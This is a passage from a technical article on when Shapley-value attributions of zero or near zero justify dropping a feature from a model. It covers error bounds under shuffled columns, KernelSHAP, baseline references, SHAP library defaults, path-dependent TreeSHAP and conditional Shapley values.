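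The eigenvalues of $A_i$, the factors by which it stretches certain functions, are all at least $1/d$. With correlated features, this alone wouldn't limit how much undoing $A_i$ can magnify a function. For example, a 2×2 triangular matrix with ones on its diagonal and 1,000 above it has eigenvalues of 1, yet its inverse can magnify a vector about a thousandfold. When the features are independent, however, the value operators are symmetric, meaning that $E_*[(v_Sf)\,h]=E_*[f\,(v_Sh)]$ for any functions $f$ and $h$. A symmetric operator only stretches or shrinks along perpendicular directions, so undoing $A_i$ multiplies the root mean square of a function by at most $d$, which gives $E_*[(f-g)^2]\le d^2E_*[(\phi_i^*)^2]$.

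Finally, $A_if$ and $B_if$ are averages of predictions, so both lie between 0 and 1. Their difference lies between −1 and 1, so its square is at most its absolute value. The mean squared score is therefore at most $\varepsilon$.

### How small the score has to be

The constant function 1/2 ignores every feature and is never more than 1/2 away from a prediction. So whatever the score, the mean squared distance from $f$ to the nearest function that ignores feature $i$ can't exceed 1/4. The theorem improves on this limit only if $d^2\varepsilon$ is below 1/4, which requires an aggregate score below 0.0025 with 10 features and below 0.000025 with 100. For a model with 10 features, the score of 0.003 in the opening example would give a bound of 0.3, which is weaker than 1/4.

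Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because a model can depend heavily on features with small scores. Take a model with ten independent binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that predicts 1 if an even number of them equal 1 and 0 otherwise. Changing any one feature flips the prediction. But the only component besides the constant is the interaction of all ten features, which is ±1/2, and the Shapley formula divides it by ten, so every feature scores ±0.05 at every input. If any one feature is unknown, the best guess at the prediction is 1/2 everywhere, and the error is as large as it can be for a model that predicts 0 or 1.

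### A tighter bound

Bhattacharjee and colleagues stop at $d^2\varepsilon$, but the components $f_S$ give a tighter bound in a few lines. Let $D_i$ be the mean squared distance from $f$ to the nearest function that ignores feature $i$. Under the extended distribution the components are orthogonal, so the nearest such function is the sum of the components without $i$, and

$$D_i=\sum_{S\ni i}E_*[f_S(X)^2].$$

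Now multiply the model by the attribution and average. Products of different components average to zero, which leaves

$$E_*[f\,\phi_i^*]=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{E_*[f_S(X)^2]}{|S|}\ \ge\ \frac{D_i}{d},$$

since no set has more than $d$ features. And because $f$ lies between 0 and 1, this average is at most $E_*|\phi_i^*|$, which is at most $\varepsilon$. Therefore $D_i\le d\varepsilon$.

One can gain another factor of two. The attribution averages to zero, so replacing $f$ by $f-1/2$ leaves the left side unchanged, and $f-1/2$ is never larger than 1/2 in absolute value. This gives

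$$D_i\le\tfrac12\,d\,\varepsilon.$$

The ten-feature parity model has $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $D_i=1/4$, so it meets this bound exactly, and no smaller constant would work. To guarantee a typical (root-mean-square) error of at most 0.1 with 10 features, this bound requires a score of at most 0.002, while the original theorem requires 0.0001.

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, apply the Shapley formula to the variance of a model's output instead of to a single prediction. With independent inputs, a feature's share of the variance is the sum in the middle of the derivation. That sum contains only squares, so its terms can't cancel to zero as they can in an ordinary attribution.

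In the other direction, the average absolute score is at most the root mean square score, which is at most $\sqrt{D_i}$. A feature that hardly changes the predictions across the extended distribution therefore has a low average absolute score there.

Analysts often drop several features at once. The error bounds then add, because the components that involve at least one dropped feature have a total mean square no larger than the sum of the separate $D_i$. Dropping five of ten features that each score 0.001 gives a mean squared error of at most 0.025, or a typical error of up to 0.16.

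All of these errors are averages. A model's predictions can change a lot at a few inputs without raising $\varepsilon$ or $D_i$ much, so a low score doesn't rule out large changes in the predictions for a small group of people.

### Shuffling the columns

A dataset doesn't contain draws from the extended distribution, but it is easy to make some. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose three steps:

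1. Permute each column of the data matrix at random, independently of the other columns.
2. Compute Shapley scores for the shuffled rows with KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, and use the shuffled rows to fill in unknown features as well.
3. Average the absolute scores of each feature.

Shuffling keeps each feature's distribution but breaks the relations between features. The model is still the one trained on the original data, and the SHAP software needs no changes.

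In the nine-cell table, the shuffle puts probability 1/16 on each of the two unseen cells where feature 1 scores 4 and −4, which raises the feature's aggregate score from 0 to 0.5. The predictions in the table range from −7 to 7, so the tighter bound on $D_1$ is $\tfrac12\cdot2\cdot0.5\cdot14=7$. The true value of $D_1$ is 6.5, and the original theorem gives a bound of 28.

The nonzero scores appear only when the shuffled rows are both the background and the inputs to explain. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a "joint-marginal" version that draws every unknown feature independently, as the shuffled background does, but can still explain real inputs. Analysts in that study rated this version the clearest of those they compared. On the nine-cell data, it would still give feature 1 a score of zero in all four data cells, because independent draws leave all the value functions in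 this example unchanged.

A single shuffle is a random sample, so on a small dataset it can fail to reveal the model's dependence on a feature. Suppose the dataset has four rows, one for each data cell. In half of all shuffles, the only row with $x_2=2$ gets $x_1=2$, and feature 1 still scores zero in every row. In the other half, feature 1 gets an aggregate score of 1.5. With thousands of rows in the same proportions, a single shuffle would give an aggregate score close to 0.5.

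Shuffling also raises feature 2's score, from 0.5 to 0.75, so feature 1 still ranks lower even though it alone determines the predictions on the data. The theorem justifies dropping a feature because its score is tiny in absolute terms, but not because it ranks last. Sarpong and Commey make a related point about Shapley scores for whole datasets, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which Shapley's axioms do not make a score suitable for choosing a subset of features.

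Bhattacharjee and colleagues support the guarantee with proofs and constructed examples. But no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried the shuffle on trained models or measured how often it changes which features an analyst would drop.

### How KernelSHAP works

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, replaces the sum over all sets of features with a regression. For one input $x$, it looks for numbers $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_d$ such that the value function is roughly additive:

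$$v_S(x)\approx v_\emptyset+\sum_{j\in S}\beta_j.$$

It chooses them by weighted least squares. The weight of a set $S$, other than the empty and full sets, is

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

and the $\beta_j$ must add up to $f(x)-v_\emptyset$. With ten features, a set of one feature has weight 0.1 and a set of five about 0.0014, so very small and very large sets count most. As Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, explain, the regression over all sets returns the exact Shapley values, even if the value function is far from additive.

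In the first two-feature example, the two one-feature sets have equal weight. On their own, they would give $\beta_1=16-10=6$ and $\beta_2=12-10=2$, which add up to 8. But the coefficients must add up to $20-10=10$, so the least-squares fit adds 1 to each and returns the attributions 7 and 3.

With many features, evaluating every set is impossible, so KernelSHAP draws sets at random with probabilities proportional to their weights. Raskutti and colleagues used 7,300 sets and 100 background rows to explain images of handwritten digits, which took about an hour. Averaging over every background row for each set takes 730,000 model evaluations for one image, yet the 7,300 sets are a tiny fraction of the possible sets of 784 pixels. With only a few features, sampling is unnecessary. *Shapley Values* (2025) compares sampled estimates with exact values in an example with four features, which have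 15 non-empty sets.

### The guarantee for estimated scores

A second theorem by Bhattacharjee and colleagues covers the numbers that KernelSHAP actually returns. If feature $i$ has an aggregate KernelSHAP score of at most $\varepsilon$ on the shuffled data, some function that ignores the feature is within a mean squared distance of

$$d^2(\varepsilon+\eta)$$

of the model, again under the extended distribution. The convergence term $\eta$ is the largest gap, over all features, between the aggregate score computed from the sample and the value it would approach with unlimited data.

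They prove this without assuming that KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values. They show that its limit is also a combination of value operators, in which the full set has weight $1/d$ and no set containing $i$ has a negative weight. The earlier proof used no other facts about the weights. Covert and Lee showed that the limit is the exact Shapley value, so the second theorem also follows from the first by adding the estimation error to the score. The tighter bound becomes $\tfrac12d(\varepsilon+\eta)$ in the same way.

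Nobody computing the scores knows the estimation error $\eta$. With ten features, the original bound is useless unless $\varepsilon+\eta$ is below 0.0025, so even when the computed score is zero, the bound is useful only if $\eta$ is below 0.0025. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that $\eta$ shrinks to zero as the sample grows, and cite Covert and Lee for evidence that it does so quickly. But Covert and Lee study the error in the scores of an individual prediction, whereas $\eta$ also includes the error from averaging over a finite set of shuffled rows.

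Their results still help in judging the size of the problem. They prove that KernelSHAP converges to the right values if the value function is bounded, but they do not prove that its estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average. They therefore construct an unbiased version whose variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of sampled sets. In 250 repeated runs on one prediction from a census income model, the original had negligible bias and much lower variance than the unbiased version, so they recommend the original. Pairing each sampled set with its complement reduced the variance further.

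*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) adds error bounds for finite samples. For bounded value functions, sampling on the order of $d\log^4d$ sets is enough to make all but the leading error term negligible. LeverageSHAP, a related method that samples sets differently, needs on the order of $d\log^2d$. The leading term shrinks only with more samples.

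Absolute values make this noise harder to average away. Suppose a feature's true score is zero everywhere, and each estimate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The aggregate score then settles near 0.008, more than three times the 0.0025 threshold, however many rows the analyst adds. Only more precise individual scores would lower it. If the estimates are unbiased, noise can only raise the expected absolute score, so analysts tend to err on the safe side, keeping features they could have dropped. This assumes that the software's optional sparsity penalty is off, since that penalty can itself set a score to zero.

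For tree models, the interventional TreeSHAP algorithm avoids sampling the sets. If an analyst gives it shuffled rows both as the background and as the inputs to explain, the only remaining error comes from the finite number of rows.

### Inputs that never occur

By design, shuffling scores the model on combinations that don't exist, such as a one-bedroom house in the largest area band. A critic can reasonably object that this makes analysts keep features that never affect a real prediction.

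In the house model that uses bedrooms only to add 200 (thousand) for an impossible five-bedroom house in band 1, the aggregate score of bedrooms is already about 4.7 on the original data, because interventional scores use unseen combinations even for real houses. Shuffling the columns makes this problem worse, raising the score to about 8.0.

The effect can be much larger in trained models. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression to Boston house prices. Ordinary shuffling gave the share of land zoned for large lots a permutation importance of about 220 in squared error, more than twice the variance of the prices. When they kept the shuffled inputs realistic, this importance fell to 0.72, and that of the crime rate fell from about 95 to 0.65. These are not Shapley scores, but an analyst who relied on ordinary shuffling would have ranked the zoning feature first.

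This is a problem for someone who wants as few columns as possible on realistic inputs, because they will keep too many. But someone checking for a hidden rule would want to find the 200 for impossible houses, and future data may contain combinations that past data did not.

The bounds limit the average error over shuffled inputs, but real inputs may be a tiny part of those, so the error on real inputs can be much larger. In the house data, the combination of one bedroom and band 1 has probability 1/13 among real houses and 4/169 after shuffling. The ratio of these probabilities, 3.25, is the largest for any house, so the mean squared error on real houses is at most 3.25 times the error on shuffled ones. Now suppose 20 binary features always agree and are equally often 0 and 1. The data contain two inputs with probability 1/2 each, but each has probability $2^{-20}$ after shuffling. The error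 on real data could then be 524,288 times the shuffled average, so the bound has no practical value unless the score is almost exactly zero.

### Resampling one feature

The distance $D_i$, which the Shapley score only bounds, is half the average squared change from the earlier check on tree ensembles. For any model, one can estimate it by redrawing feature $i$ in each shuffled row $X$ to get $X'$:

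$$D_i=\tfrac12\,E_*\bigl[(f(X)-f(X'))^2\bigr].$$

This is because, with the other features held fixed, the two predictions are independent draws from the same distribution, so half their mean squared difference is its variance. Without feature $i$, the best prediction is the mean of that distribution, and its mean squared error is the same variance. Averaging this variance over the other features gives $D_i$.

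Dividing this quantity by the variance of the predictions gives the total Sobol index, a standard measure of how simulation models respond to their inputs. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, explain that the index includes a feature's interactions as well as its main effect, and that it describes a model as a whole and is not meant to explain the prediction at a particular input. Huang and Joseph (2024), in *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices*, use the index to select features.

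For deciding whether to drop a column, the index has clear advantages over a shuffled Shapley score. It equals the error that the theorem only bounds, and it needs no convergence term for sampled sets of features. Testing ten features on 1,000 shuffled rows takes 11,000 model evaluations, one for each row plus one for each combination of row and feature. For predictions between 0 and 1 and $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of the estimate is at most $\sqrt{D_i/(2n)}$. If $D_i$ is 0.001, the standard error with 1,000 pairs is at most about 0.0007.

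This version still runs the model on unseen combinations, so it shares the critic's problem. We can avoid this by starting from real rows and drawing the new value of feature $i$ from its distribution given the other features. *An approximation theoretic perspective of the Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) shows that the total index then equals the error of the best approximation that doesn't use the feature, measured on the actual data distribution, even if the features are correlated. The nine-cell table shows how much the choice of distribution matters.

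| Measure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate score, original data | 0 | 0.5 |
| Aggregate score, shuffled data | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Half the mean squared change, shuffled data | 6.5 | 6 |
| Half the mean squared change, realistic draws on original data | 0.125 | 0 |

Only the last row shows that feature 2 is redundant on the data. When $x_2=1$, feature 1 is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the prediction changes between −1 and 0. When $x_1=2$, feature 2 is equally likely to be 1 or 2, but the prediction stays at 0. In the other data cells, one feature determines the other, so there is nothing to resample.

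Realistic draws require an estimate of how each feature depends on the others, which is hard to make when there are many features. Borgonovo and colleagues convert each feature to a normal scale, predict it from the other features, shuffle the prediction errors and convert back. The resulting draws have the right distribution if the converted features follow a multivariate normal distribution, and are approximate otherwise.

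Even with perfect draws, the errors from dropping features don't add as they do when the features are independent. For example, two features that always match both have an index of zero, but dropping both can ruin the predictions. The analyst therefore has to recompute the index for the remaining features after dropping one column and before dropping another.

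## Zeros that come from the reference input or the software

Baseline Shapley values fill in unknown features from one fixed reference input $b$. If $x_i=b_i$, revealing feature $i$ replaces a value with itself, so every contribution is zero. The attribution is therefore zero regardless of how the model uses the feature.

For example, MNIST images of handwritten digits show white strokes on a black background. The RDocumentation page for the R functions `kernelshap()` and `permshap()` suggests a single row with every value "off" as a possible reference for such images, which here means an all-black image. Every black pixel then scores zero. But an open-topped 4 differs from a 9 mainly in the black pixels across the gap at the top. Turning those pixels white might change a classifier's answer from 4 to 9, even though each of them scores zero. With an all-white reference, the pixels in the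 gap can get nonzero scores, and the fully white pixels in the strokes score zero instead.

The same thing happens with tabular data. Suppose a bank explains its credit scores by comparing each applicant with a reference applicant who is a man. Sex then gets an attribution of zero for every man, even if the model adds 50 points to men's credit scores, so only the women's attributions can reveal the rule.

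### When baseline zeros show that a model ignores a feature

Baseline scores can also cancel. Take a model with two binary features that predicts 1 if exactly one of them equals 1, and 0 otherwise. With the reference (0, 0), feature 1 gets these scores:

| Input | Prediction | Feature 1 revealed first | Feature 1 revealed second | Score of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
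| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

If the data contain every input except (1, 0), feature 1 has a Shapley attribution of zero at every data point. But the predictions at (0, 1) and (1, 1) differ, so the model depends on feature 1 within the data.

As with interventional scores, the remedy is to check every point on a grid containing all combinations of the values chosen for each feature. Each feature's chosen values must include its reference value. If feature $i$ has a baseline score of zero at every point, the model ignores feature $i$ on that grid.

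The proof uses the components $f_S$. In the baseline version, $f_S(x)$ is zero whenever some feature $j$ in $S$ has its reference value, because the terms with and without $j$ then cancel. We can therefore start at the reference input and change a few features at a time.

1. Change only feature $i$. Every component that involves another feature is zero, so the score is $f_i(x_i)$. Since the score is zero, $f_i$ is zero for every value in the grid.
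2. Change feature $i$ and one other feature $j$. The score is $f_i+f_{ij}/2$, and $f_i$ is already known to be zero, so $f_{ij}$ is zero too.
3. Continue with three features, then four, and so on. When $k$ features including $i$ differ from the reference, the previous steps have removed every component containing $i$ except the one for all $k$ features. The score is that component divided by $k$, so the component must be zero.

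After $d$ steps, no component containing $i$ remains, so the model ignores feature $i$ on the grid.

The check can skip inputs where feature $i$ has its reference value, since those scores are always zero, but it must cover all the others. Each of those other inputs brings in one new component value, which a designer can set to give the score at that input any value. A model can therefore have a nonzero score for feature $i$ at only one input, chosen by the designer. With 20 binary features, the check must cover 524,288 inputs.

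The grid also has to contain the reference. Sarpong and Commey list the population mean among the common references, but the mean of a binary feature is usually not a value that the feature can take. Suppose two binary features are each 0 and 1 equally often, the reference is (1/2, 1/2), and the model is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(8\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right)^2-1\right).$$

When $x_2$ is 0 or 1, the second factor is 1 and the prediction is $x_1-1/2$. When $x_2$ is 1/2, the factor is −1, which reverses the effect of feature 1. At the input (1, 1), feature 1 therefore contributes −1/2 if it comes first and +1/2 if it comes second, which averages to zero. It also scores zero at the other three real inputs, although it alone determines the predictions at all four. The whole attribution, ±1/2, goes to feature 2. Including the value 1/2 in the grid reveals the problem, because feature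 1 scores −1/2 at (1, 1/2).

### Background samples

In practice, users supply a background dataset instead of a full data distribution, and the software fills in unknown features with values from the dataset's rows. A single row gives baseline scores, while multiple rows give interventional scores for the distribution of those rows rather than of the full data.

The SHAP library is the standard Python software for these scores. The settings described here are from version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026 (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026). In the documentation of KernelExplainer, the library's implementation of KernelSHAP, SHAP's developers suggest using the whole training set as the background for small problems, and a single reference value or a summary made by clustering for larger ones.

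A feature whose value matches every background row gets an exact zero. In the adapted copy of KernelExplainer's code in Proks (2024), *SHAP explainers for SCANVI*, the code finds the features that differ from at least one background row, runs the regression on those alone, and leaves the other scores at zero. Version 0.52.0 of SHAP still has the method that finds the differing features, and Polo Club's *Class KernelSHAP* documents the same step in a separate implementation.

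These zeros are correct for the chosen background, but the claim in a code comment that such a feature has no impact on the model is too strong. Suppose 1% of patients have a rare condition, and the background is a random sample of 100 patients. There is a 37% chance that none of them has the condition. If none does, the condition scores zero for every patient without it, however much it affects the model's output. If the analyst explains predictions for another random sample of 100 patients, there is a 13% chance that the condition is absent from both samples and has an aggregate score of exactly zero. With 1,000 patients in the background, the chance that none has the condition falls to about 0.004%.

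The choice of background also affects which inputs score zero. In the linear house model, the three-bedroom houses score zero for bedrooms. If a small background sample averaged two bedrooms, the two-bedroom houses would score zero instead.

Users may not know how large their background is, because the library sometimes draws a smaller sample from the data they supply. Since version 0.52.0 it has logged a message when it does this, but Python hides messages at that level by default. The R functions draw 200 rows at random if the user supplies no background.

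### Ten features by default

Exact zeros in KernelExplainer more often come from its `l1_reg` setting. Lundberg and Lee's proof that KernelSHAP's regression returns Shapley values requires a regression with no penalty on the coefficients. The `l1_reg` setting adds a feature selection step based on the lasso, a regression that penalises the total absolute size of the coefficients and so sets the weakest ones to exactly zero. The software then refits the remaining features without the penalty.

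Since SHAP 0.47.0, released in March 2025, the default has been `num_features(10)`, which keeps only the top ten features in each explanation and sets the rest to exactly zero. A model with 50 features therefore has at least 40 zeros in every explanation. The release candidate notes for SHAP 0.53.0 list no change to this default.

The earlier default selected features only if the software had sampled less than 20% of the possible sets of features. The software samples $2d+2048$ sets by default, which is more than 20% for models with up to 13 features. Upgrading the library therefore introduced at least one forced zero per explanation for a model with 11 features, two for 12 and three for 13, even if the model and data stayed the same.

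The ten remaining scores must still add up to the same total, so they include whatever the dropped features contributed. Suppose a linear model has 11 features, one with a true score of 0.9 and ten with larger positive scores. Selection drops the feature that scores 0.9, and the second fit adds 0.09 to each of the other ten. The software has already sampled all 2,046 sets, so more sampling wouldn't help. If selection drops the same feature at every input, that feature's aggregate score is exactly zero.

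With more features, whether a score is zero can also depend on chance. Methods like KernelSHAP sample at random, so they can explain the same prediction differently on repeated runs. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) discusses this instability. A feature near the cutoff can therefore score zero in one run and not in the next.

The shuffling procedure of Bhattacharjee and colleagues needs this selection switched off, because their guarantee for small scores does not cover zeros created by the selection. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documents the same option and states that setting `l1_reg` to 0 or `False` disables it.

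### Rounding and the scale of the output

Whether a small score rounds to zero depends on the units of the prediction. If a feature raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.10% to 0.14%, the change is 0.0004 on the probability scale, which prints as 0.000. On the log-odds scale, the same change is about 0.34. KernelExplainer uses the scale of the model's output unless the user chooses the log-odds link. The tree software uses log-odds by default for a binary classifier built with the XGBoost library.

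Changing the scale of the model's output can also reveal cancellation. Suppose the expected probability is 0.5 with nothing known, 0.7 with feature 1 known, 0.9 with feature 2 known and 0.7 with both known. Feature 1 adds 0.2 when feature 2 is unknown and subtracts 0.2 when it is known, so its score, the average of the two, is zero. KernelExplainer's log-odds link converts the four expected probabilities before taking differences, which changes the contributions to about +0.85 and −1.35 and the score to about −0.25. If the model ignored feature 1, the score would be zero on both scales.

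### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

For trees and sums of trees, the SHAP library can compute scores without background data. It does this with the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, which starts at the top of each tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the input. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went down each. Kumar and colleagues classify it as a conditional method, because the rows in a branch share the feature values that lead to it.

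The weights can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. The following tree has eight training rows, with the counts in brackets, and predicts $x_2$ exactly:

```
                  x1 = 1 ?
                /          \
            no (4)        yes (4)
             /                \
        x2 = 1 ?            x2 = 1 ?
        /      \            /      \
    no (3)   yes (1)    no (1)   yes (3)
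      |         |         |         |
      0         1         0         1
```

With nothing known, the expected prediction is 1/2. Knowing that $x_1=1$ leads to the right-hand branch, where three of the four rows have $x_2=1$, so the expected prediction rises to 3/4. Once $x_2$ is known, the prediction equals $x_2$ in both branches, and revealing $x_1$ changes nothing. For an input with $x_1=1$, the score of feature 1 is therefore

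$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac34-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12\cdot0=\tfrac18.$$

Inputs with $x_1=0$ get −1/8. An algorithm that always chose the best split would split on $x_2$ first and stop there. But random forests often consider only a random subset of the features at each split, so they can produce a tree like this one.

Kumar and colleagues write that TreeSHAP is not set up to credit features that have no effect, because the trees contain no information about features outside the model. This is true of a feature that appears in no split, but Feature 1 appears in a split, which is enough for it to get credit.

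With interventional TreeSHAP and the eight training rows as background, the expected prediction stays at 1/2 when $x_1$ becomes known, because half the rows have $x_2=1$. Feature 1 therefore scores zero. The exact-zero theorem applies to interventional TreeSHAP on any complete grid that includes the background values.

No such theorem holds in general for the path-dependent version. Subtracting 1/4 from the predictions in the tree's right-hand branch, with the same training rows, gives the model $x_2-x_1/4$. Learning that $x_1=1$ raises the expected prediction by 1/8, from 3/8 to 1/2, if $x_2$ is unknown, and lowers it by 1/8 if $x_2$ is known. These two contributions cancel, as they also do when $x_1=0$, so feature 1 scores zero at all four inputs, even though all four occur in the training data and changing feature 1 always changes the prediction by 1/4.

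These scores also depend on the order of the splits. A tree that splits on $x_2$ first can represent the same function and fit the same eight rows, but its path-dependent scores differ.

| Model | Path-dependent, $x_1$ split first | Path-dependent, $x_2$ split first | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2-x_1/4$ | 0 | −3/32 | −1/8 |

*Score of feature 1 at the input (1, 1).*

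The path-dependent version thus lacks what Sarpong and Commey call implementation invariance, which means that models that make the same predictions get the same attributions. If the features are exactly independent in the training data, the branch weights match the interventional averages and the theorem applies again. A feature that appears in no split is also safe to treat as ignored, but one can check this by reading the trees, without computing any scores.

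Users can get path-dependent scores without choosing them. Since version 0.47, SHAP's TreeExplainer has used the interventional method if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent method otherwise. The developers recommend 100 to 1,000 random background rows for the interventional method. The tree explainer in shapiq, another Python library, uses the path-dependent method by default.

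TreeExplainer also has an `approximate` option, off by default, which uses a single order of the features instead of averaging over all orders. At each split, it credits the feature used with the resulting change in the average prediction. Suppose a tree represents the earlier model that predicts 1 if exactly one feature equals 1, the training data contain all four inputs equally often, and the first split is on $x_1$. The average prediction is 1/2 before that split and 1/2 in both branches after it. Feature 1 therefore scores zero at every input, while feature 2 gets ±1/2. Full TreeSHAP would give both features the same score at each input, either 1/4 or -1/4.

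### What to know before interpreting a zero

Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions are meaningful only together with the assumptions behind them, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. To interpret a zero from the SHAP library, a reader needs to know at least the following settings.

| Setting | Default in version 0.52.0 | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The general `Explainer` chooses one automatically | Which explainer produced the score |
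| Background data | Supplied by the user; optional for path-dependent TreeSHAP | How many rows it has, and whether the feature's value matches all of them |
| `l1_reg` in KernelExplainer | `num_features(10)` | Whether the model has more than ten features, and whether the analyst switched selection off |
| `feature_perturbation` in TreeExplainer | `auto` | Whether the scores are interventional or path-dependent |
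| `approximate` in TreeExplainer | `False` | Whether the scores average over all orders |
| Output scale | Model output for KernelExplainer, raw tree output for TreeExplainer | The units of the score and the number of decimals shown |
| Library version | – | Whether the defaults were different, and whether a later release fixed an error |

The software version affects which bugs are present as well as which defaults apply. Version 0.47.1 corrected wrong SHAP values for missing data in some tree models. Version 0.51.0 fixed a bug that made path-dependent scores come out as "not a number" with small backgrounds. An analyst's own code could turn those values into zeros when filling in missing values.

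## Correlated features and conditional Shapley values

In the nine-cell table, feature 1 scored zero throughout the data because predictions for inputs that never occur cancelled its real effect. Conditional Shapley values avoid such inputs because they fill in unknown features from their distribution given the known ones. But learning one feature's value also changes the distribution of the features correlated with it, and conditional Shapley values attribute the resulting change in the expected prediction to the feature that was learned. A feature that the model never uses can therefore get a nonzero attribution.

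### Two identical features

Suppose a dataset contains the same measurement twice, so that $X_1=X_2$ in every row, and the model is $f=x_1$. Let $z$ be the measurement minus its average. Under the conditional rule, revealing either feature also reveals the other. The first feature revealed therefore changes the expected prediction by $z$ and the second changes nothing, so each feature scores $z/2$. Feature 2 has a nonzero score in every row where the measurement differs from its average, even though the model doesn't use it.

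| Model | Conditional scores of features 1 and 2 | Interventional scores of features 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $z/2$ and $z/2$ | $z$ and 0 |
| $x_2$ | $z/2$ and $z/2$ | 0 and $z$ |
| $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$ | $z/2$ and $z/2$ | $z/2$ and $z/2$ |
| $x_1-x_2$ | 0 and 0 | $z$ and $-z$ |

The first three models make the same predictions on the data. Conditional scores depend only on those predictions, so they are the same for all three. Raskutti and colleagues use the third model to show that a formula can contain two features even though each is redundant given the other.

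The last model predicts 0 in every row, so both conditional scores are zero. Its formula still uses both features, as the interventional scores show, and it would predict 2 for a new input (3, 1).

The model $x_1$ doesn't use feature 2 anywhere, but feature 2 still gets a nonzero conditional Shapley value when the two features are correlated. So a nonzero conditional score, unlike a nonzero interventional one, doesn't prove that the model depends on the feature anywhere.

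### What conditional zeros prove

Zeros at every data point, on the other hand, prove more under the conditional version. Suppose feature $i$ has a conditional score of zero at almost every data point, meaning everywhere except on a set of probability zero. Then the other features, written $X_{-i}$, determine the prediction on the data:

$$f(X)=E[f(X)\mid X_{-i}]\quad\text{with probability one.}$$

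The result requires only that the predictions have finite variance.

To prove it, note that the conditional value function $v_S(X)$ is the best prediction of $f(X)$ from the features in $S$, in terms of mean squared error. For any set $S$ without $i$, split the model into three parts:

$$f=v_S+(v_{S\cup\{i\}}-v_S)+(f-v_{S\cup\{i\}}).$$

The first part is the best prediction from $S$, the second is the correction from adding feature $i$, and the third is the remaining error. Geometrically, $v_S$ and $v_{S\cup\{i\}}$ are projections of $f$ onto nested spaces, so the three parts are orthogonal and the product of any two averages to zero. Multiplying $f$ by the middle part and averaging therefore leaves the mean square of the middle part. Applying this to every contribution in the Shapley formula, with weights $w_S$, gives

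$$E[f(X)\,\phi_i(X)]=\sum_{S\not\ni i}w_S\,E\bigl[(v_{S\cup\{i\}}(X)-v_S(X))^2\bigr].$$

If the score is zero almost everywhere, the left side is zero. The right side is a sum of squares with positive weights, so every contribution of feature $i$ is also zero almost everywhere. When feature $i$ comes last, its contribution is $f-E[f\mid X_{-i}]$, so $f=E[f\mid X_{-i}]$ almost everywhere, which proves the claim.

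The contributions at a single input can still cancel. In the two-feature tree, the features are independent, so the two versions of the Shapley value agree and feature 1's conditional value at (1, 1) is also a misleading zero. Only zero values across the whole dataset rule out cancellation.

An analyst can drop several features at once if each has a conditional Shapley value of zero throughout the data. If features 1 and 2 both qualify, removing feature 1 doesn't change the predictions, and feature 2 then adds nothing to the features that remain. Total Sobol indices of zero don't justify dropping several features together, because two identical features both have an index of zero even if the model depends on one of them. When $f=x_1$ and the two features share the value $z$, their conditional Shapley values are $z/2$ each, which indicates that the analyst shouldn't drop both.

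Small scores are informative too. Conditional scores average to zero over the data, so the argument behind the tighter bound for shuffled rows also works here. If predictions lie between 0 and 1 and feature $i$ has an aggregate conditional score of $\varepsilon$, then

$$E\bigl[(f(X)-E[f(X)\mid X_{-i}])^2\bigr]\le\tfrac12\,d\,\varepsilon.$$

This average is over real inputs, so the bound has no need for impossible combinations.

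The converse of the zero result fails, because a redundant feature can have nonzero conditional scores, as feature 2 does when $f=x_1$. The nine-cell table, whose data are four equally likely cells, illustrates both the result and the failure of its converse:

| Data cell $(x_1,x_2)$ | Prediction | Conditional score of feature 1 | Conditional score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
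| (2, 1) | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At (1, 1), if we learn that $x_1=1$ first, the expected prediction falls from 0 to −1. If we already know that $x_2=1$, the expected prediction is −1/2, and learning $x_1$ lowers it by 1/2. Feature 1's conditional score is the average of these two changes, −0.75. Its interventional scores were all zero in these cells, but three of its four conditional scores are nonzero, so they no longer hide the dependence.

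The aggregate scores are 0.375 for feature 1 and 0.25 for feature 2, so the feature that determines the predictions now ranks higher. An analyst could drop feature 2 without changing any prediction on the data, but it still gets a positive score because it provides information about feature 1.

### Shapley effects

The sum of squares in the proof also arose separately in sensitivity analysis, which studies how a model's inputs drive the variation in its output. Because the projections are nested, each mean square equals the increase in the variance of the best prediction when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The sum is therefore the Shapley value of feature $i$ in a game where the value of a set $S$ of features is $\mathrm{Var}(E[f(X)\mid X_S])$, the variance that $S$ explains.

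Art Owen derived these values for independent inputs in 2014. Two years later, Song, Nelson and Staum recommended them for dependent inputs and called them Shapley effects. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* argues for them on the theoretical grounds that they are never negative, add up to the output variance, and exist even when some combinations of inputs can't occur. Most authors divide them by that variance to get shares. In the nine-cell example, the variance is 0.5 and the shares are 62.5% for feature 1 and 37.5% for feature 2.

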